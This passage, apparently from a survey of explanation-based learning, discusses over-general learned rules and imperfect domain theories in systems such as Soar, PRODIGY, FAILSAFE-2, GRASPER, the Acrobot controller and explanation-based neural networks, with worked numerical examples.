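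Soar's developers were writing about over-general learned rules in 1986, and the risk remains. Soar traces back through preferences only if the programmer enables that option. The manual gives the example of a step marked as the worst choice, which Soar takes only after exhausting the others. If the step's result is correct only because the other choices were tried first, the learned rule will omit that condition.

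Memory can hide knowledge in much the same way. When Soar recalls a fact from long-term memory, it treats the fact as part of its temporary work, so the learned rule doesn't require the fact to be true and may still apply after the fact has changed. Soar also has no access to why its memory returned that fact rather than another, which may simply be that the fact was the most active at the time. Some programmers use this behaviour when teaching Soar through instructions, because they want a rule that works without the instructions. They then have to add tests for the situation the instructions described, or the rule will apply too widely.

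Soar's manual defines an over-general rule as one that can apply where the original problem-solving would never have occurred. A correct rule produces exactly the results that the original problem-solving would have produced. Over-general rules are therefore one kind of incorrect rule. A rule can also be incorrect because it does the wrong thing in the right situations. For example, a program that raises a single alarm if at least one sensor gives a high reading might learn a rule that raises a separate alarm for every such sensor.

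These definitions compare a rule with the program's own reasoning, not with the world. If Soar had worked from the default weight of 5, a rule that reproduced its reasoning perfectly would count as correct and would still lead it to break the glass table. If a rule meets the manual's definition of correctness, learning has introduced no new errors, but the original theory may still contain some. A rule can pass Soar's automatic checks without meeting that definition, because Soar's developers have not yet written filters for every source of incorrect rules they have identified.

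### From "this step succeeds" to "this step is best"

Sometimes the proof is sound and complete, but the program uses it to support a stronger claim than it proves. Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, found this in LEX2, a program that learned which steps to try in integration. LEX2 proves that moving the constant outside the integral sign leads to a solution for integrals such as ∫5x² dx, and then stores a rule to prefer that step.

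The rule gives bad advice for ∫0x⁴ dx. Moving the zero outside the integral sign eventually leads to the right answer, as LEX2 proved, but it would be better to multiply out the zero first, which leaves only ∫0 dx. LEX2 had assumed without proof that the rule's step was the best one.

Flann and Dietterich describe an inductive leap in which a program proves that preconditions are sufficient for a broad concept, such as "this step succeeds", and then treats them as the exact definition of a narrower concept, such as "this is the best step". The proof doesn't support the narrower definition because it contains no comparison with other steps.

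Mitchell and colleagues had shown how to change the goal concept so that a step counts as useful only if it lies on the best path to a solution. This makes the claim explicit, but the program must then prove that no other path is better, which may mean examining all of them. A theory that makes it easy to prove that a step leads to a solution can become intractable for proving that the step is best. The same gap exists for machines, where a proof that full throttle will take an aircraft to its target height doesn't show whether a gentler setting would get it there with less fuel and less strain on the engine.

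The leap also occurs outside problem-solving. Flann and Dietterich discuss OCCAM, a program by Michael Pazzani that had a theory of coercion. Given an account of one country threatening to stop selling an essential product to another, OCCAM derived the general conditions under which such a threat succeeds and used them as the definition of an economic sanction. Pazzani had to add features to its descriptions of events before the definition included an important condition, that the threatened country would have to pay more for the product elsewhere.

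Flann and Dietterich used a chess program called Wyl2 to test three ways of learning narrower concepts, including the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Standard EBL and a version that uses several examples rarely found the correct definition, and their success depended heavily on how the programmer had written the domain theory.

For example, a small theory of cups allows two ways for a cup to be easy to grasp: it can have a handle, or it can be a small cylinder made of insulating material. The theory contains no other alternatives, so standard EBL can learn only two definitions, one for each possible proof. The version that uses several examples can also learn a third definition, covering both kinds of cup, by keeping the part that their proofs share. Neither method can express the concept "cup with plastic sides", however many plastic cups it is given.

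Flann and Dietterich's own method, induction over explanations, also keeps the shared part of the proofs but compares the details of the examples as well. Given one cup made of plastic and another with plastic sides and a metal bottom, it requires plastic sides and leaves the material of the bottom open, as long as the theory allows it. Given an all-plastic cup and an all-china one, it requires the sides and bottom to be the same material. The method needs more examples than standard EBL, but Flann and Dietterich found the number acceptably small, and the method was less sensitive to how the theory was written. It still makes an inductive leap, since two plastic cups may have been plastic by coincidence, but unlike in standard EBL, further examples can correct it.

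### Treating the theory as fallible

Mitchell and colleagues had already expected that programs with imperfect theories would need to combine explanations with multiple examples. They describe UNIMEM, a program by Michael Lebowitz that looked for patterns in the voting records of members of the US Congress, such as midwesterners voting for farm subsidies, and then tried to explain them. They also suggest the reverse order, in which the program generalises each example through its explanation and then compares the results. This would take fewer examples than ordinary similarity-based learning, but they acknowledge that the program would still make inferences it could not justify.

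Researchers working on Soar looked for ways to repair mistakes without giving up logical explanations. Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, proposed correcting the decisions that faulty knowledge leads to, while leaving the knowledge itself in long-term memory. Laird and colleagues (1990), in *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance*, state that EBL needs a complete and correct domain theory. They used guidance from outside the program to correct and extend its theory, and demonstrated the technique with a robot arm, a camera and real blocks, but their approach depends on the guidance being right.

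DeJong (2006), in *Toward Robust Real-World Inference*, proposed a more fundamental change, in which a conclusion needs both analytic and empirical evidence. The analytic evidence is a valid derivation from an expert's account of the domain, and the empirical evidence is agreement with observations of the real world. DeJong presented a simple algorithm based on this idea and proved that it is tractable and robust with respect to the real world.

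In the approach DeJong (2009) calls EBL++, the program may assume that a particular bird flies if this helps to explain an observation, without concluding that every bird flies. It builds several plausible explanations, each of which implies something about cases it hasn't seen. It weights each explanation by its probability given the data and the theory, and may reject an explanation or replace it with a better one as it gets more data.

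The disagreement about end tables shows how this could work. Suppose a designer starts out 90% confident that tables weigh 5 and allows a 10% chance that they weigh 2. Seeing the red box stand changes nothing, as before. Then a fragile table breaks under a crate that weighs 4. If this would happen 2% of the time when tables weigh 5 and 80% of the time when they weigh 2, the two explanations have relative probabilities of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Confidence in the default falls from 90% to about 18%, whereas standard EBL would have left the rule unchanged.

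Sun and DeJong (2005), in *Explanation-Augmented SVM*, had already built a working system of this general kind. A support vector machine (SVM) is a statistical method that separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Sun and DeJong's program uses its domain theory to explain why an example belongs to its class. The explanation, which they call a statistical conjecture and not a proof, identifies the features that matter. The program then copies the example with all the other features set to zero. If the explanation is right, the original and the copy should receive the same score.

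For each example xᵢ, with class yᵢ (either 1 or −1) and copy vᵢ, the program looks for feature weights w and a constant b that

minimise ½‖w‖² + Q Σ δᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 and |w·xᵢ − w·vᵢ| ≤ δᵢ.

The first condition puts every example on the correct side of the boundary. The second allows the scores of an example and its copy to differ by δᵢ, and Q sets the penalty for such differences. Suppose an image of a handwritten character has a stroke of length 3 and a smudge of size 2, and the explanation uses only the stroke. The example is then (3, 2), its copy is (3, 0), and their scores differ by twice the weight given to smudges. If Q is unlimited, this weight must be zero. If Q is zero, the program ignores the explanation and becomes an ordinary SVM. In between, it pays attention to smudges only if the data make this worth the penalty. (A further term in the full method allows for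 mislabelled or overlapping examples.)

The program chooses Q by cross-validation, trying different values and testing each on examples held back from training, so the data determine how much weight it gives the expert's knowledge. Sun and DeJong also derived an upper limit on the program's error rate that shows when explanations help. With perfect explanations, the main term in the limit depends on the square of the distance over which the copies, rather than the originals, are spread out. If removing irrelevant features halves this distance, the term falls to a quarter.

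In experiments on handwritten Chinese characters, explanations helped more when the characters were harder to tell apart and when the domain knowledge was better. Even with extremely misleading knowledge, the method did little worse than an ordinary SVM. It also improved the classification of proteins and news articles. *Explanation-Based Feature Construction* (Lim, Wang and DeJong, 2007) later used prior knowledge to build new features for recognising Chinese characters, which worked particularly well on the most difficult pairs.

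DeJong's 2009 talk gives a simpler example of knowledge that helps without supplying the answer. Ketches and schooners are both two-masted sailing boats, and a statistical program has difficulty telling them apart in photographs. The program can learn far more from labelled photographs if it is told that the difference depends on which mast is higher, even though this doesn't tell it which boat is which. If the hint were wrong, the photographs could expose the mistake.

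This is a good way to handle fallible theories, but it replaces the original guarantee with a weaker one. Sun and DeJong's limit on errors holds with high probability, not certainty, and it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Fitting an aircraft with a different engine breaks that assumption. Their experiments were also on classification, where a wrong label doesn't affect the next case. Q is a single number that represents confidence in the domain knowledge as a whole. If that knowledge is right about ninety-nine sturdy tables and wrong about one made of glass, cross-validation is likely to select a high value of Q, and the program will rely on the theory for the glass table too.

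## Learning which step to try in a search

PRODIGY is a planning program that learned search-control rules from its own attempts to solve problems. Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton created it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s to test whether learning could make a planner measurably faster. Like STRIPS, it is given the preconditions and effects of each action. It works backward from the goal, looking for an action that would achieve it and then for actions that would satisfy that action's preconditions.

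*Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) uses a drill press as an example. To drill a deep hole in a metal part, the press needs a twist drill and the part needs a small guide spot, which only a spot drill can make. PRODIGY plans to make the spot, switch to the twist drill and then drill the hole.

At each point, PRODIGY has to choose which unfinished plan to continue, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to use it on. A bad choice can lead to a long, fruitless search before the program goes back and tries something else. Control rules guide these choices in three ways:

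| Kind of rule | Example | Possible harm if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Use the spot drill that is already in the press, and consider no other | The program never finds plans that need a different drill |
| Reject | Do not roll a part that must end up polished | The program never finds plans that involve rolling |
| Prefer | If two parts need holes, start with the one already in the press | The program tries a worse order first, but can still reach the others |

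Veloso and colleagues warn that select and reject rules need careful use, because they can remove a solution from the search altogether.

### How PRODIGY learned from a failure

After a search, PRODIGY's learning component went through the record and picked out choices worth explaining. *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book of the same name, describes four kinds. PRODIGY learned to prefer choices similar to one that had led to a solution, and to reject choices similar to one that had failed. If a choice undid something the plan had already achieved, PRODIGY learned only a preference, since some conflicts between goals are unavoidable. If every option but one failed, it learned to select the remaining one.

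The goal concept here is a statement about the search, such as "this action fails for this goal". To prove it, the program needs facts about how it searches as well as about drills and metal parts. Minton and Carbonell, in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, describe a theory that covers both. Zito-Wolf considers a program's own behaviour an especially good subject for EBL, because people designed that behaviour and can describe it exactly.

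One of PRODIGY's test domains was a machine shop, where a typical problem is to make a part both cylindrical and polished. Rolling the part makes it cylindrical, and so does turning it on a lathe. Suppose PRODIGY tries rolling first. Rolling heats the part, the polisher works only on cool parts, and no machine in the shop can cool it. Polishing the part before rolling it doesn't help, because rolling ruins the finish. PRODIGY gives up on rolling and finds a plan that uses the lathe.

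The learner then proves that rolling had to fail. A rolled part is hot, polishing requires a cool one, no available action makes a part cool, and rolling removes any polish the part already has. Generalising this proof gives the following rule:

If the current goal is to make x cylindrical and x must also end up polished, the controller rejects rolling x.

In *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL*, Kambhampati, Katukam and Qu (1995) present almost the same rule, learned by a later planner called UCPOP+EBL. Their version also requires that the part is not polished at the start. They add that most unsuccessful branches in their planner ended only because the search reached a depth limit. The planner had not shown that these branches were hopeless, so it had no failure to explain.

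The weakest step in the proof is the claim that no action makes a part cool, which depends on the list of actions being complete. If the shop installs a cooling bath, the rule becomes over-general, and the program will keep rejecting rolling because it stored the rule without the proof.

People can write over-general rules too. *PRODIGY Version 2.01* (Minton, Knoblock and colleagues, 1989) includes a file of hand-written rules for the machine shop. One rule prevents the program from rolling a part that needs polishing, but someone has disabled it and added a rule against rolling anything. The new rule is simpler and does little harm while the lathe is available, but without the lathe, the program could not plan to make even an unpolished cylinder.

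### When a correct rule slows the search

The risk that even a correct rule costs more to check than it saves is known as the utility problem. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, describes how PRODIGY estimated both sides for each rule it learned. Averaged over all the occasions on which the program checks the rule, the comparison is:

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × fraction of checks on which it applies) − average cost of a check

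Suppose the polishing rule applies on 1 check in 20 and saves 200 milliseconds each time. It then saves an average of 10 milliseconds per check. If a check takes 4 milliseconds, the rule has a utility of 6 and is worth keeping. If the rule has many more conditions and takes 15 milliseconds to check, its utility is −5 and the program would be faster without it.

To deal with this problem, PRODIGY first simplified each new rule so that it took less time to check, partly by using domain knowledge that people had supplied. It then monitored the rule during later problems and discarded it if checking it took more time than it was estimated to save. According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. The estimates could be wrong, because several redundant rules might share the credit for a saving, which could make a good rule look useless.

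The formula also has no term for solutions that a rule causes the program to miss. Dropping a condition makes a rule faster to check and makes it apply more often, so an over-general rule can score better than a correct one. If the blanket rule against rolling takes 1 millisecond to check, applies on 1 check in 10 and appears to save the same 200 milliseconds, its utility is 19, compared with 6 for the polishing rule. PRODIGY guarded against such rules by requiring a proof, and the utility test could not have replaced that requirement.

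### Minton's experiments

Minton tested PRODIGY on three kinds of problem: stacking blocks, moving a robot and objects between rooms, and scheduling work in a machine shop. As Zito-Wolf describes, the experiments used several hundred randomly generated problems and had three phases. PRODIGY first learned rules from selected training problems. It then stopped learning and measured the rules' utility in a settling phase. Finally, it attempted test problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

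The learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times faster, about as much as hand-written rules did. In two of the three domains, they also worked better than STRIPS's method of storing useful sequences of actions. Both the simplification of rules and the utility test were critical to the result.

Zito-Wolf had expected the advantage to grow more clearly with problem size. If a planner has three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences. Rules that remove one option at each step leave 1,024, which makes the search about 58 times smaller. With twenty steps, the same rules would make it more than 3,000 times smaller. Minton's results showed a consistent speedup, but it did not clearly grow with problem size in this way.

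The conditions also favoured learning. Minton ordered the training problems from easiest to hardest because PRODIGY learned better rules from simple problems and tended to learn rules too specific to be useful from long or complicated ones. Bhatnagar and Mostow (1994), in *On-Line Learning from Search Failures*, point out that PRODIGY could not solve 39 of the original 100 scheduling test problems because the problems lacked some of the necessary information.

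Most of the useful rules came from failures and conflicts between goals. Etzioni (1990) argues in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that PRODIGY's learning depends on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same kind of step inside themselves. Clearing a block is recursive because the program may first have to clear the block on top of it, and so on up the pile. The proofs for piles of three and four blocks differ, so each produces its own narrow rule. In Minton's domains, explanations of success tended to be recursive and explanations of failure did not, so the advantage of learning from failure may not carry over to other domains.

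Etzioni tested this theory by building STATIC, a program that derives control rules from action descriptions without solving any training problems. It matched PRODIGY's performance in all three of Minton's domains. Veloso and colleagues later reported that STATIC produced rules considerably faster and that its rules were usually better, although it missed some that PRODIGY could learn from examples. In these domains, most of the benefit came from analysing the action descriptions rather than from the worked examples.

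### Forbidding steps without a complete proof

To prove that a step must fail, PRODIGY has to rule out every way of continuing from it, which can take too long to be worthwhile in the middle of a search. Bhatnagar and Mostow's program FAILSAFE-2 learns while it is still working on a problem, using much shorter explanations. From each failure it derives a *censor*, a rule that forbids a step in certain situations.

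FAILSAFE-2 assumes, without checking, that at least one solution never breaks the censor. Bhatnagar and Mostow call such a censor preservable. Their example is the task of painting a red block green. A rule to keep some blue paint available is preservable, because the program can paint the block green without using up the blue, but a rule to keep the block dry is not, because every solution involves wet paint.

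The program declares a failure if it reaches a dead end, if existing censors forbid every available step, if a step undoes a goal it has already achieved, or if it has generated ten new states without achieving its current goal. It then explains why the current state doesn't satisfy the goal, using a list of conditions that cannot be true together. For example, a block cannot be on B if it is on D. The program attributes the failure to the most recent step that caused the conflicting condition and uses goal regression to turn the explanation into a censor on that step.

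In one problem, the program had to put block A on block B, and B on block C. It put A on D, reached a dead end, and learned never to stack a block on any block except its destination. This censor rules out some valid plans but is preservable, because the program can always put a block on the table instead.

Later, the program put A on B too early, could not then move B onto C, and went back to the point where it was holding A. No other permitted step from there led to a new state. Its explanation was that A should be on B but was in the robot's hand, so it attributed the failure to picking A up. This left out the real mistake, which was the order of the goals. The resulting censor forbade picking up a block from the table to put it on another block, although that is the only way to get it there.

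FAILSAFE-2 can recover because its censors postpone steps instead of deleting them. If it runs out of permitted steps, or generates fifteen states without achieving its current goal, its censors may be blocking every solution, so it overrules one censor in one state, choosing the state where the most goals are already satisfied. If this leads to the goal, it works out the general conditions under which the successful steps work and adds them to the censor as an exception. In the example, the censor became a sensible rule not to pick up a block until its destination is clear.

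With learning, FAILSAFE-2 solved this problem after visiting 28 states, compared with 187 without learning. Its 11 censors blocked steps 56 times. The program overruled 9 of these decisions, but only 2 of the 9 helped it reach the goal. If it had overruled those two first, it would have visited only 21 states.

### How FAILSAFE-2 compared with PRODIGY and STATIC

Bhatnagar and Mostow compared FAILSAFE-2 with a combination of PRODIGY and STATIC, in which PRODIGY proposed steps using STATIC's rules. The comparison therefore doesn't test the rules that PRODIGY learned for itself. PRODIGY also ran inside FAILSAFE-2, which slowed it down somewhat, so the times are only a rough guide. Each of these tests used 50 problems that FAILSAFE-2 had not seen in training:

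| Domain | FAILSAFE-2 before learning | FAILSAFE-2 after learning | PRODIGY with STATIC's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 45 solved in 8,872 seconds | 50 solved in 259 seconds | 50 solved in 181 seconds |
| Machine shop | 24 solved in 23,157 seconds | 44 solved in 6,099 seconds | 44 solved in 175 seconds |
| Stacking blocks, with an extra recursive action | 45 solved in 6,483 seconds | 50 solved in 921 seconds | 33 solved in 14,843 seconds |

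(The times include unsuccessful attempts, which the program abandoned at a fixed limit.)

FAILSAFE-2 did better than PRODIGY only when the actions involved recursion. The extra action in the last row lets the robot grasp the second block from the top of a tower, and it caused very long calculations in PRODIGY's backward search. In the domain with a robot and rooms, FAILSAFE-2 learned 283 censors but improved so little that the difference could have been due to chance. It took 15,795 seconds, compared with 1,000 for PRODIGY with STATIC's rules. Some goals in that domain need a long series of steps, such as fetching a key from a distant room, and a program that works backward from the goal handles these better.

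Bhatnagar and Mostow also tried adding FAILSAFE-2's censors to PRODIGY and STATIC, but using all of them brought no improvement. They then kept only the 25 most frequently applicable censors that had never needed an exception. On 100 block problems, many of them harder than before, this reduced the number of states by 41% and the average plan from 53 steps to 26, but it saved no significant time. Never having needed an exception is weaker evidence for a rule than a proof, but it was a useful way to choose among unproved rules.

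### What an over-general rule costs a planner

The most common problem is lost time. FAILSAFE-2 loses time whenever it searches an area where its censors have blocked every solution or overrules the wrong censor. Even helpful censors take time to check. When Bhatnagar and Mostow added censors to a good search method for the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order, the program visited half as many states but took about twice as long.

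A censor can also lead to a poor plan, because it may remove all the shorter solutions and leave only a longer one. FAILSAFE-2 searches for any plan that succeeds, not the best one. Its solutions to the 8-puzzle averaged 60.1 moves, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 18.9. Some of this difference may come from its search method, which follows one line of moves as far as it can and accepts the first solution it finds. In the original blocks test, however, its plans averaged 7.2 steps, compared with 9.3 for PRODIGY with STATIC's rules.

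A missed solution is more serious, because the user may conclude that the task is impossible. In PRODIGY, a faulty reject rule can rule out a solution permanently. FAILSAFE-2 should eventually reconsider every step it has postponed, but on larger problems it often reaches its time limit first. It also cannot correct the rules it learns about the order in which to pursue goals.

None of these faults causes the planner to accept a plan that fails the planner's own test. Veloso and colleagues explain that PRODIGY4.0, a later version, simulates each plan as it builds it. It adds an action to the finished part of the plan only if the action's preconditions hold in the simulated state, and it stops only when that state satisfies the goal. Control rules affect which actions it considers, but not this test. If a simulated sequence ends in disaster, the program goes back and tries another, with no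 effect on the real world.

The simulation uses the same descriptions of actions as the learning, so it cannot detect mistakes in them. If the description of the drill press omits the fact that thin parts bend, PRODIGY will accept a plan that ruins a thin part, whether or not it has learned any rules. Its developers built a separate module, EXPERIMENT, to refine the descriptions when the real results differ from the predicted ones, but those differences appear only when a machine carries out an action.

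## Learning to act on a physical system with an approximate model

Bennett and DeJong (1996), in *Real-World Robotics*, describe how a plan can fail when a robot carries it out, even though a sound planner has proved that it achieves the goal. Small differences between the planner's description of the world and the world itself combine to cause the failure.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a block. The domain theory says that a gripper fits around any object narrower than the gap between its fingers, and the camera gives the block's width as 50 mm. The program proves that a gap of 51 mm is enough and learns to open the gripper 1 mm wider than the object. Every step of the proof is valid, but if the camera can be wrong by 2 mm, the block may be 52 mm wide, in which case a finger will come down on top of it. Even if the width is exactly right, the gripper has only half a millimetre to spare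 on each side, so a small error in the block's position can also make a finger hit the block. The proof doesn't account for these errors because the domain theory requires only that the gap be wider than 50 mm, which makes 51 mm as good as 70 mm.

DeJong, Hutchinson and Spong, in *Integration of Machine Learning and Sensor-Based Control in Intelligent Robotic Systems*, list many sources of error. A camera lens distorts positions, pixels round them off, and movement blurs them. A robot's joints and links bend, and its motors and sensors have their own dynamics. Some of these effects are far larger than their causes. For example, a planned path that changes direction about as quickly as the arm's flexible parts vibrate can excite the vibration and make a self-adjusting controller unstable. A planner whose model leaves out the vibration has no basis for avoiding that path.

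A more detailed model would help, but a robot's circumstances change too much for one model to cover them all. DeJong, Hutchinson and Spong contrast the robot with a valve in a chemical plant, which always controls the same flow of the same fluid. A robot may swing a heavy object quickly one moment and position a small part precisely the next.

### Rules with quantities to adjust

Bennett (1990) built a robot system called GRASPER that, after a failed grasp, keeps the rule it used and adjusts the numbers in it. A program could instead learn a censor, a rule against picking up similar blocks. Bennett argues against censors in *Reducing Real-World Failures of Approximate Explanation-Based Rules* because they restrict the generality of a plan.

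GRASPER's rules mark some quantities as approximate and allow the program to tune them. When the program detects a failed expectation while the robot is carrying out a plan, it builds a qualitative explanation, which describes how each quantity affects the chance of success without saying by how much. In the block example, the failed expectation is that the fingers will pass on either side of the block. The chance of this rises as the gap between the fingers widens, and falls as the block's true width or the error in its position increases. The program controls only the gap, so it opens the gripper wider next time, which it can do without a measurement of the camera's error.

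A second explanation may favour the opposite change. When the robot takes a piece from a crowded tray, a wider gap makes a finger more likely to hit a neighbouring piece. The best setting then lies in between, and the program needs experience of both kinds of failure to find it. Bennett compared GRASPER's failure rate with and without tuning on the task of picking up all the pieces of a children's puzzle.

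Bennett and DeJong later developed this idea into a general method. In *Permissive Planning*, DeJong and Bennett (1993) aim for plans that tolerate a mismatch between the planner's beliefs and the world. They contrast this with reactive methods, which respond to sensor readings after each action without trying to predict its effects. A permissive planner still predicts, but it uses its failures to make its plans less sensitive to prediction errors.

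*A Machine Learning Approach to Planning in Complex Real-World Domains* (Bennett, 1993) replaces the conditional guarantee of a proof with a target success rate and a required degree of confidence. Its algorithm produces a plan that meets both requirements if one is possible. Otherwise, it returns the plan with the best success rate it can achieve.

Bennett acknowledges that the algorithm needs many examples. To be 95% confident that a fixed plan succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a success rate of 99%, the number is 299. The program also needs new evidence each time it changes the plan. Bennett therefore used a quicker approximation that relies on heuristics to decide how to refine a plan. It performed well when a robot had to grasp unfamiliar flat objects and orient parts by tilting a tray, but this is weaker support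 than the statistical claim.

Tuning can correct a wrong amount but can't add a cause that the theory leaves out. If the puzzle pieces are oily and the theory doesn't mention friction, the robot may keep dropping them at every gap the program tries. Bennett's full algorithm would at least detect that the plan falls short of its target. If the theory has the direction of an effect wrong, the program will at first make failures more frequent. The method also has to fail to learn, which is acceptable when failure means dropping a puzzle piece but not when it means stalling an aircraft.

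### Explanation-based control and the Acrobot

GRASPER starts with approximate numbers and adjusts them. In explanation-based control, the domain theory describes only the qualitative behaviour of the system, such as which quantities rise when others rise, and the numbers come from observation. DeJong, Hutchinson and Spong describe seven steps:

1. The program observes a person or a specialised control system solving a problem that it cannot yet solve.
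2. It constructs a qualitative explanation of why the expert's actions produced the desired effects.
3. It generalises the explanation using EGGS.
4. It calibrates the result with the measurements taken during the demonstration.
5. It interpolates between the measured points to estimate how the system will behave elsewhere.
6. It adds new points whenever it uses the result.
7. If the observations contradict the explanation, it looks for a different one.

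The planned test was air hockey, in which a robot arm hits a puck across a table. The friction varies, and the puck's path is so sensitive to the first impact that nobody can hit the same shot twice. It is therefore hard to obtain an accurate equation for the puck, but easy to state that a harder hit makes it go faster. Suppose a paddle speed of 1 metre per second sends the puck off at 1.5, and a paddle speed of 3 sends it off at 4.5. To get a puck speed of 3, the program would interpolate and try a paddle speed of 2. The program uses the explanation to choose which quantities to measure, then estimates the size of the effect from the measurements.

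In *Swinging up the Acrobot*, DeJong and Spong (1994) applied explanation-based control to the Acrobot, a two-link robot arm named after an acrobat on a high bar. The arm swings in a vertical plane. Its first link hangs from a fixed joint, the shoulder, and its second hangs from the first at the elbow, which has the only motor. The task is to swing the arm from hanging to upright by moving the elbow back and forth.

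Spong and Praly (1997), in *Control of Underactuated Mechanical Systems*, give the Acrobot's equations of motion. With a₁ and a₂ for the angular accelerations of the shoulder and elbow, they are:

m₁₁a₁ + m₁₂a₂ + h₁ + φ₁ = 0

m₁₂a₁ + m₂₂a₂ + h₂ + φ₂ = τ

Here τ is the motor's torque, the h terms come from the speed of the links, and the φ terms come from gravity. The first equation has a zero because the shoulder has no motor, so the program can influence the shoulder only through the elbow. An elbow acceleration of a₂ contributes −(m₁₂/m₁₁)a₂ to the shoulder's acceleration.

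The size of this contribution depends on how far the elbow is bent. For two uniform links, each 1 metre long and weighing 1 kilogram, the formulas reduce to m₁₁ = 5/3 + cos q and m₁₂ = 1/3 + ½ cos q, where q is the elbow angle. When the arm is straight, the contribution is about −0.31a₂, so accelerating the elbow one way pushes the upper link the other way. At 90 degrees it is −0.2a₂. It reaches zero at about 132 degrees, then changes sign. When the arm is fully folded, it is +0.25a₂, so accelerating the elbow pushes the upper link in the same direction.

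This reversal is a problem for a qualitative theory. A program given only demonstrations with a nearly straight arm could learn that moving the elbow always pushes the upper link the opposite way. That over-general rule would give the wrong direction whenever the elbow is bent past 132 degrees. Interpolation can also cause errors. If the program has measured the effect only for a straight arm and a folded one, it will estimate −0.03a₂ at 90 degrees, less than a sixth of the true value. The sixth step matters because one more measurement at 90 degrees would correct this estimate.

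The usual approach in control theory starts from the equations. Spong and Praly use partial feedback linearisation, which calculates the torque needed to give the elbow whatever acceleration the designer chooses:

τ = (m₂₂ − m₁₂²/m₁₁)a₂ + h₂ + φ₂ − (m₁₂/m₁₁)(h₁ + φ₁)

The designer then chooses elbow movements that add energy to the swing. The formula cancels the effects of gravity and of the links' motion, so it needs accurate values for every mass and length. If a link is heavier than in the model, the formula cancels only part of these effects, and the elbow doesn't move as intended.

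DeJong and Spong compared their explanation-based strategy with two controllers derived by more conventional methods. DeJong's 1995 case study found savings in time and energy and greater robustness to unmodelled dynamics. Its description of the system fits the Acrobot, and any solution has to drive that system far into a non-linear region where chaotic motion is typical. The robustness is plausible because a controller calibrated on the real machine accounts for some of the effects that the equations omit. However, DeJong claims superiority only "in some respects", and success on one system is weak evidence of how often the approach would work on others.

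Explanation-based control relies on agreement with measurements near the points it has observed, rather than on a proof. DeJong, Hutchinson and Spong considered some form of stability analysis the "most crucial" remaining work. A controller is stable if small disturbances die away instead of growing. Without such an analysis, a successful swing shows only that the controller handled that swing, not that it would recover from a slightly different one. The program can replace a badly wrong explanation, but only after the machine has behaved unexpectedly and only if the theory allows a better explanation.

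### Learning from the slopes of an explanation

Tom Mitchell, the first author of the 1986 paper on explanation-based generalisation, later worked with Sebastian Thrun on a method that replaces the expert-written theory with neural networks that learn from data. *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control* uses a separate network for each of the robot's actions to predict the state that will follow if the robot takes that action in a given state.

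The goal is to learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. The robot then chooses the action with the highest value. After each attempt at the task, the program goes through three steps:

1. **Explain.** It uses the action networks to predict, after the fact, each state that the robot passed through and the final reward.
2. **Analyse.** It calculates how much the reward would have changed if each feature of an earlier state had been slightly different. These rates of change are the slopes of Q.
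3. **Learn.** It adjusts its estimate of Q to fit both the observed rewards and the calculated slopes.

The second step corresponds to carrying a goal back through a proof. The program applies the chain rule of calculus, multiplying the slopes of the networks from the end of the attempt back to the start. Suppose the final reward falls by 0.02 for every degree the robot points away from its goal, and each of the last two actions multiplies an error in direction by 1.5. The slope two steps before the end is then −0.02 × 1.5 × 1.5 = −0.045 per degree. A feature that makes no difference to the outcome has a slope of zero, just as the stacking rule leaves out the colour of the box.

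Slopes are useful because they let the program estimate rewards for states near an example. If the robot starts 10 degrees off and earns a reward of 0.6, that value alone isn't enough to estimate the reward at 12 degrees. With a slope of −0.045 per degree, the program can estimate it as 0.6 − 2 × 0.045 = 0.51.

The program looks for the function Q̂ that makes this total as small as possible over the observed states:

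Σ [(Q̂ − observed value)² + c × (slope of Q̂ − slope from the explanation)²]

The weight c sets how much the program relies on the explanation. For one step, it is 1 minus the prediction error as a fraction of the largest possible error. For several steps, the program multiplies the weights of the individual steps. With errors of 10% on each of three steps, c is 0.9³, or about 0.73. With errors of 80%, c is 0.2³, or 0.008, and the slopes have almost no effect. A longer explanation gets less weight, just as a longer proof from imperfect rules deserves less confidence.

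Mitchell and Thrun tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal from any starting position without hitting the walls or an obstacle. The robot had five actions, and its state consisted of the distances and angles to the goal and the obstacle. They trained nine sets of action networks, using between 5 and 8,192 examples for each network, so that some domain theories were much more accurate than others. They then measured how often the robot succeeded from new starting positions as it gained experience over about 100 attempts, and averaged the results over three runs.

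The method learned from fewer attempts than a program that used only the observed rewards, and more accurate domain theories gave better results. With the least accurate theories, it performed only about as well as that program. Mitchell and Thrun also ran the experiment without the weight c to show how much the method depends on it when a theory is poor.

The tests had no sensor noise, and each action always had the same effect in the same state. The domain theories were wrong only because their networks were trained on too few examples, which is a milder fault than leaving out a force or describing a machine that has since changed. Mitchell and Thrun also mention a successful experiment with a real robot.

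The weight c replaces the logical guarantee, but it is a heuristic, and Mitchell and Thrun leave open how generally it works. It measures the accuracy of a network's predictions, while the program uses their slopes. If the predictions differ from the true values by a small ripple, 0.01 × sin(100x), they are never wrong by more than 0.01, but their slope can be wrong by as much as 1. The program could then give full weight to an explanation whose slope has the wrong sign.

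When the program detects that the model is bad, it learns from experience alone. This limits the lasting damage a bad model can do to what the robot learns, but the robot must then make more attempts, some of which end in collisions. The learned function also has no preconditions. It gives a value for every state, including states unlike any the robot has encountered, so an inspector cannot tell from the function where it stops being reliable.

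### Explicit preconditions from a few demonstrations

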